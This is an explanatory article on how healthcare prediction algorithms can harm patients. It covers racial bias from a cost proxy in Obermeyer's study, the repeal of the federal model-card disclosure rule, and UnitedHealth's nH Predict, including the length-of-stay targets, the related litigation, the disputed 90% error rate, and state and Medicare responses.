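Regular accuracy checks would not catch a model that accurately predicts a poor proxy. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues described one in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, a 2019 study in *Science*. They examined software that a large hospital used to choose patients for a program with extra nursing help and easier appointments. The software ranked patients by predicted cost.

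The algorithm did not use race as an input, and it predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. But care for Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because Black patients had less access to care. As a result, at the score that automatically put patients into the program, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

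To measure the effect, the researchers ran a simulation that swapped the healthiest white patients above the cutoff for sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cutoff. This raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers then worked with the software's maker on a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost, which reduced the bias by 84%. Most of the bias therefore came from the choice of what to predict, and the maker could fix it without collecting new data.

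News reports identified the maker as Optum, which is owned by UnitedHealth Group. Optum replied that predicted cost was only one of several things hospitals should consider when choosing patients. That is sensible advice, but the hospital in the study automatically enrolled its highest-scoring patients.

Obermeyer's team had studied one algorithm at one hospital. The algorithms in Ross's 2020 investigation used the same method, but they came from several companies and were in use at hospitals around the country. Obermeyer has since made a similar criticism of algorithms that predict length of stay.

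The lesson applies to the sepsis model too. Wong and colleagues checked whether version 2 worked worse for patients of any race, ethnicity, sex or age, and found no major differences beyond those explained by how common sepsis was in each group. This is reassuring, but their definition of sepsis counted only patients for whom a clinician had ordered both cultures and antibiotics. If doctors miss sepsis more often in one group, those patients are recorded as not having sepsis, so the check misses them too.

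### The federal disclosure rule

A hospital could have spotted several of these problems before using a model if it had known what the model predicted and whose records it was trained on. In December 2023, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which certifies health records software, finalized a federal rule called HTI-1 that was meant to provide this information. According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), the rule covered any tool that learns relationships from training data and uses them to support decisions, regardless of risk.

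From January 2025, certified software that offered such a tool had to give users 31 pieces of information about it. These included who built and paid for the tool, what data it was trained on, how its developer had validated it and what its known risks were, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). People in the industry call these disclosures "model cards". Developers also had to manage the risks of their tools.

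ONC has now decided to drop both requirements. It had proposed removing 34 of the certification program's 60 criteria, Healthcare Dive reported, but the final rule, HTI-5, removed only 14. The rule did abolish the model cards. HTI-5 came out in October 2026 and takes effect on December 28, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report to Congress. As of early December, the disclosure requirement was still in force.

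ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the model cards while caring for patients, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and for a federal rule against discrimination. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the government expects HTI-5 as a whole to save $1.55 billion. Most public comments on the model cards opposed removing them. Some commenters pointed out that the cards' real readers were the hospital committees that buy software and check its safety.

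The commenters have the stronger argument. A committee deciding whether to buy a model has time to read about its training data, even if a nurse responding to an alert does not. Leaving the matter to the FDA doesn't help much either, because the agency doesn't review many of the tools in hospital records software.

Still, the model cards would not have replaced the Michigan study. Epic already gave its customers an information sheet for the sepsis model, with AUCs that were correct by Epic's own definition of sepsis. A careful reader might have learned from a model card that "sepsis" meant sepsis that had been billed for, which is a good reason to test the model, but HTI-1 did not require anyone outside the company to do so.

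From December 28, hospitals that want this information will need to require it in their contracts, as Nonalgorithmic recommends. A big university hospital can probably insist on this, but a small hospital that gets its prediction models bundled with its records software has much less bargaining power and is less likely to have researchers who could test the models.

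## UnitedHealth's nH Predict algorithm and the end of rehabilitation coverage

Members of Medicare Advantage plans often don't know that their insurer uses a prediction model, while a hospital can at least refuse to buy one. Medicare Advantage covered 32.8 million people in 2024, or 54% of everyone in Medicare, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *STAT's Denied by AI series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024). The government pays the insurer a monthly sum for each member, and the insurer keeps more of that sum, up to a legal limit, when it pays for less care.

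Many older patients can't go straight home after a stroke or a broken hip and first spend time in a skilled nursing facility, a nursing home that provides daily nursing or therapy. Traditional Medicare pays for up to 100 days of this care after a three-day hospital stay, provided the patient needs skilled care every day. Ross and Herman's four "Denied by AI" stories, which the Pulitzer Prizes have republished, describe how nursing homes for decades kept patients as long as possible and sometimes billed for care that patients didn't need or never received. Many experts think such patients often do better at home.

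Tom Scully, who ran Medicare under President George W. Bush, saw a business opportunity in this. He bought a small data company for $6 million because he liked its algorithm, and renamed it NaviHealth. NaviHealth offered to manage an insurer's patients for the first 60 to 90 days after they left the hospital, in return for a share of the savings. UnitedHealth bought NaviHealth in 2020 for $2.5 billion.

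### From a prediction to a denial

A NaviHealth case manager enters details about the patient into the algorithm, nH Predict, including diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function. One question is how much trouble the patient has eating with a spoon. The software looks for similar people in a database of 6 million past patients and produces a six-page report that includes the hours of therapy the patient will need and a discharge date. NaviHealth ran the algorithm while the patient was in the hospital and again when the patient arrived at the nursing home.

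The case manager, usually a nurse or therapist, then follows the patient's progress and collects the medical records. If the case manager thinks the patient may no longer qualify for coverage, a physician at NaviHealth reviews the case and decides whether the insurer will stop paying. If coverage ends, the patient can stay at their own expense.

Frances Walter, an 85-year-old from Wisconsin, went into a nursing home in 2019 with a shattered shoulder. nH Predict estimated that she would be ready to leave in 16.6 days. A NaviHealth medical director cited that number in arguing that Walter had recovered enough to lose coverage. Two days later, on the 17th day, her insurer stopped paying. Walter lived alone, and according to her medical notes, her pain was at the top of the scale and she could not dress herself or use the toilet without help. She spent her life savings and enrolled in Medicaid,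 the public program for people with low incomes, to continue her treatment. More than a year later, a judge called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative" and found that it owed her for more than three weeks of care.

Walter's records are direct evidence that a NaviHealth physician used the prediction to justify ending coverage, but they are not evidence about UnitedHealth, because her insurer was Security Health Plan and UnitedHealth did not yet own NaviHealth.

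### How the prediction became a target

Former employees told Ross and Herman that managers became much stricter about the predicted dates after the 2020 purchase, and internal documents support their account. In 2022 NaviHealth told case managers to keep their patients' total days in nursing homes within 3% of the days nH Predict had estimated. In 2023 it cut the margin to less than 1%. For ten patients with a predicted total of 100 days, that meant a combined stay of less than 101 days.

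The target applied to total days, so one patient could stay longer than predicted if others left sooner. Suppose nH Predict estimates that ten patients will need 10 days each. Nine of them need 8 days, and the tenth gets an infection and needs 28. Together they need 100 days, so the case manager can meet the target without sending anyone home early. But if a second patient gets an infection, the group needs 120 days, and the case manager can get down to the 101 days the target allows only by cutting 19 days of needed care.

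Bad luck of this kind would be common. One case manager had 27 patients, and the software allotted one of them 17 days. If predictions are typically wrong by five days in either direction, the average stay of 27 patients will vary by about a day by chance, or 6% of a 17-day stay. Chance variation averages out over a year, but a company presentation tracked case managers' results month by month.

The target also counted "short stays", in which a patient soon returns to the hospital or chooses to recover at home. A patient who became dangerously ill on the third day would therefore have made the target easier to meet.

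NaviHealth also applied the dates to individuals, telling case managers to time their reviews so that patients could leave on exactly the predicted day. In the first group of ten, if everyone's coverage stopped on day 10, the tenth patient would lose 18 days and the nine healthier patients would lose none. Ruth Etzioni, a biostatistician in Seattle, warned that the neediest patients would suffer and said that nobody can know at admission how a patient's condition will change.

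Even a perfect prediction of how long similar patients stayed would not show how long they should have stayed. Ziad Obermeyer, who had found racial bias in software that used cost as a proxy for need, told the reporters that length of stay "is not some biological variable". It also depends on whether patients have family to help them, a home they can get around in and money to pay for extra days. If a patient went home after 12 days because she couldn't afford to stay longer, she would appear in the data as someone who needed only 12 days.

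NaviHealth said that its database includes other Medicare Advantage members, and insurers had cut some of their stays short. Unless the company corrects for this, earlier denials will make the algorithm predict shorter stays for later patients, which could lead to more denials. NaviHealth has not explained in detail where the data come from or published any study of the algorithm's accuracy, and the FDA does not review the algorithm.

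### What the staff and UnitedHealth say

Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, was the only one of the three former case managers in the November 2023 story who agreed to be named. NaviHealth had fired her that spring for missing her goals, including the length-of-stay target, and for filing documents late. She recalled a 78-year-old man who couldn't yet climb the stairs in his home after knee surgery. Her manager told her to ask the nursing home whether it had taught him to "butt bump" up and down them. Lynch said Medicare's rules did not seem to support extending his stay, so the case may show that the rules were too strict for him rather than that NaviHealth broke them.

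Other cases are harder to defend. In 2021, employees complained in internal messages that a physician had cut off patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics, which Medicare counts as skilled care. A supervisor replied that the physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". LeadingAge, which represents nursing homes, told the Senate about a similar case. nH Predict had predicted that the patient would leave after 13.2 days, but the patient had a prescription for another 16 days of intravenous medicine, and the insurer did not cover those days.

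UnitedHealth has consistently denied using nH Predict to refuse care. It gave its fullest explanation in a court filing, UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). According to the filing, the company's roughly 2,000 case managers, whom it calls care coordinators, may approve coverage, but only its 122 or so physicians may deny it, and they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on the algorithm. Staff use nH Predict to plan ahead, the company says, for example by arranging home care or ordering safety equipment before the patient leaves. A spokesperson told Ross and Herman that the 1% target was one of several performance measures and did not apply to any individual patient's care.

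The two accounts are less contradictory than they look. In the same filing, UnitedHealth acknowledges that care coordinators use nH Predict to help decide when to review whether a patient still qualifies. A physician may therefore make every denial while the algorithm influences the timing of the reviews. A patient first reviewed on day 17 can lose coverage that day, 13 days earlier than a patient first reviewed on day 30 could.

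A 2020 training document is harder to reconcile with UnitedHealth's account. If a nurse argued that a patient could not safely leave, case managers were to reply that nH Predict based its projections on comparable patients around the country, and to ask, "Why would this patient be any different?" NaviHealth said the document was meant to draw out evidence from nursing homes, but the question puts the burden on the patient to prove the prediction wrong.

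Together, the documents are strong evidence that managers pressed case managers to follow the algorithm, but weaker evidence that it dictated the physicians' decisions. This is because much of what the reporters learned about the physicians came from staff who sent them cases and saw their decisions but could not see the reasoning behind them.

Several former employees blamed managers rather than nH Predict, which they said gave them a quick picture of a patient's condition and likely needs. One supported it because it was meant to help people return sooner to their homes, where they usually want to be and are less likely to catch an infection. These employees are probably right that the target did more damage than the software, since an estimate of 17 days is harmless if a case manager can ignore it. But they could judge only whether the predictions seemed reasonable for the patients they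 saw, not whether the database was biased.

### Counting denials and appeals

Ross and Herman could not establish how often NaviHealth's physicians denied coverage or how often those denials were wrong. They did find that Medicare Advantage patients were filing more fast-track appeals against the end of rehabilitation services, from about 96,000 in 2020 to more than 227,000 in 2022.

The reporters said the cause was unclear. Enrollment grew by only about a fifth over those two years, so it can't explain most of the increase. But 2020 is a poor baseline because the pandemic kept many people out of hospitals and nursing homes. Patients may also have become more willing to appeal. The totals cover every Medicare Advantage insurer, including those that didn't use NaviHealth.

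Winning an appeal often brought only a few more days of coverage. A former case manager said a supervisor told her to request new medical records as soon as a patient won, so that the company could start another review. Gary Bent, a retired physics professor recovering from brain surgery, won two appeals in July 2022 and lost a third within days. He went home with a fever, and the next day an ambulance took him back to the hospital, where he spent three weeks with bacterial meningitis. The denial may not have caused the infection, but his fever so soon after brain surgery made him a poor candidate for discharge. NaviHealth said it sometimes issues repeated denials because an obstacle to going home, such as the lack of a wheelchair ramp, has been resolved, and sometimes because it disagrees with the appeal decision.

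The best figures on denials come from the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, which began its inquiry after the first STAT story. In October 2024, its majority staff reported in *Refusal of Recovery* that UnitedHealthcare, UnitedHealth Group's insurance arm, had denied 10.9% of requests for post-hospital care in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022.

These are refusals of prior authorization, which come before care begins, so they leave out people like Walter, who lost coverage partway through. The increase is also hard to attribute to nH Predict. Two employees told Ross and Herman that NaviHealth had used the algorithm to screen such requests until the summer of 2023. The company avoided the question at the time, but in a 2026 court filing it largely supported their account, saying that care coordinators stopped using nH Predict in prior authorization in May 2023. It also said that physicians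 never relied on the tool to deny these requests.

But NaviHealth also had restrictions written by people. According to the December 2023 story, frontline staff could not approve rehabilitation for most permanent nursing home residents, or for patients whose dementia affected their therapy. They had to send those requests to a physician, and employees said physicians usually denied them. A nursing home resident with a broken hip could therefore face a harder review than someone with the same injury who lived in an apartment. NaviHealth said these cases were complex and needed a physician's expertise. If the restrictions raised the denial rate, banning the algorithm would not have reversed that increase.

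### Medicare's rule on individual assessment

NaviHealth dropped most of these restrictions in November 2023, two months before Medicare's new rule took effect. It said the change followed an internal review and had nothing to do with federal scrutiny. The rule requires insurers to assess each patient individually and lets them use their own criteria only where Medicare's are not "fully established". After the STAT series, more than fifty members of Congress wrote to CMS asking for closer oversight of the plans, according to Ziegler (2026), an article in the *Columbia Law Review*.

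The central requirement dates back to at least 1987, when a federal judge held in *Fox v. Bowen* that nursing home patients have a right to an individual assessment and that Medicare's contractors may not deny therapy by "blanket rules". Toby Edelman, a lawyer at the Center for Medicare Advocacy, thinks NaviHealth's targets violated that ruling. NaviHealth says its physicians already provide individual assessments.

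This makes the rule hard to enforce. An auditor will find a physician's name and a Medicare criterion in a denied patient's file whether the physician spent an hour or a minute on the records. To tell the difference, the auditor would also need to know how long physicians spent on each case and how often denials fell on the date the algorithm had predicted. Medicare's fines are also usually too small to affect an insurer's finances, and Medicare rarely stops an insurer from enrolling new members.

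### Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth

In November 2023, families of UnitedHealth members sued the company in federal court in Minnesota. The first named plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle in 2022 at 91. According to the *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), UnitedHealth stopped paying for his nursing home after less than three weeks, while he was still relearning to balance. His family paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month until he died a year later. Medicare limits coverage to 100 days, so they would probably have had to pay for much of that year anyway, but whether UnitedHealth should have paid for the weeks before that limit is in dispute.

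The complaint corroborates the STAT series less than it may appear to, because it cites the series as its source for how nH Predict works and for the 1% target. The plaintiffs' medical histories are new evidence, though UnitedHealth disputes many of the details.

Judge John Tunheim's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), issued in February 2025, dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides the state laws they relied on. Tunheim let two contract claims proceed. UnitedHealth had told members in its coverage documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make decisions, and a court can determine whether the company kept that promise without deciding what Medicare should cover. The court "need only review insurance documents to resolve these claims", he wrote, as quoted in the Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage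 advances*.

Tunheim also excused the plaintiffs from first finishing Medicare's five-stage appeals process, which can take years. Other courts may not do the same. Humana, which faces a similar suit, argues in its *Defendants' Response to Plaintiffs' Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2025) that precedent in its own federal circuit does not allow such an exception.

The most important ruling since then came in March, when Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins ordered UnitedHealth to hand over records going back to 2017 (*Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, 2026). They include documents on how nH Predict works, whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions, and how the company evaluated and paid the staff who used it. UnitedHealth must also produce its internal AI board's reviews of the tool. But it may withhold the data, rules and source code, which Elkins did not consider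 relevant to a contract claim. The plaintiffs may therefore learn how managers used the predictions without being able to test whether the predictions were any good. Elkins did not decide whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions.

In September 2026 Elkins allowed UnitedHealth to amend its answer. In *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026), the company had asked to add a defense based on the filed rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits that would in effect change a price regulators have accepted. No court has yet decided whether the plaintiffs can represent other members. The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gives them until December 31, 2026 to ask to do so, and the case should be ready for trial in about December 2027. Both dates may move later, because Elkins has since told the parties to propose extensions.

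### What the 90% error rate counts

The plaintiffs' best-known allegation is that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. According to BenefitsPRO (2023), this figure is the share of appealed denials that judges reversed, not the share of all predictions or denials that were wrong. The amended complaint also counts reversals in the insurer's internal appeals.

If an insurer issues 1,000 denials and patients appeal ten and win nine, the reversal rate is 90%, but the number of wrong denials could be anything from nine to 999. Patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the reversal rate would overstate the share of all denials that were wrong. But some patients with the strongest cases are too ill to appeal.

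The plaintiffs undermine their own figure in two ways. They allege that UnitedHealth usually doesn't contest appeals that reach a judge, and if so, a patient can win there without anyone examining whether the denial was justified. The figure also leaves out the first appeals patients make when their nursing home coverage ends, which outside contractors hear. Several plaintiffs lost at that stage. Carol Clemens, who was relearning to speak and walk, lost three appeals heard by one contractor, Livanta.

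They offer no source for the 90% beyond "information and belief", a legal phrase for something a party thinks is true but can't yet prove. Their estimate that only 0.2% of patients appeal comes from a study of plans sold under the Affordable Care Act, which is a different market. UnitedHealth Group denies the error rate in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) and suggests that the reversal figure describes Medicare Advantage insurers in general.

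The 90% figure is a reason to investigate nH Predict, but it doesn't measure the algorithm's error rate. That would require comparing the days it predicted with the days patients turned out to need. Finding the error rate for the denials would require independent clinicians to review a random sample of them, including the ones nobody appealed. Nobody has published either rate.

### State laws and Medicare's own AI program

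Several states have passed laws on AI denials since the series. Under California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, a health plan may not let AI deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A physician or another qualified clinician has to decide. A 2025 Texas law forbids insurers' reviewers to use an automated system to make such a denial, even in part. An Arizona law that took effect in July 2026 requires a medical director to review each such denial individually.

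These laws would not have helped Walter or Lokken. Federal law overrides state regulation of Medicare Advantage plans, except for rules on licensing and financial solvency, and the court dismissed most of the claims in the Lokken case on the same principle. Even where the state laws apply, most require a clinician to make the decision, which UnitedHealth says its physicians have always done. The Texas wording may be stricter, since it could cover a denial in which a physician relied on a prediction.

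Medicare's own AI pilot, WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), applies to its traditional program, which had required prior authorization for very few services. The pilot began in January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and is due to run through 2031. Private technology companies use AI to screen requests for selected procedures that Medicare considers prone to waste, such as steroid injections in the spine and some knee surgery. Only a clinician can refuse a request.

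WISeR does not cover nursing home stays, so it can't cut off a patient in the middle of rehabilitation. Medicare also has good reason to look for waste, as it did when nursing homes were padding their bills. But it pays the companies a share of the money they save by preventing unnecessary care, much like the deal Scully's NaviHealth offered insurers. Medicare says it adjusts the payments for the quality of the companies' decisions. It can also check those decisions much more easily than Ross and Herman could, because it pays the patients' later bills and can see whether those refused care ended up in the hospital.
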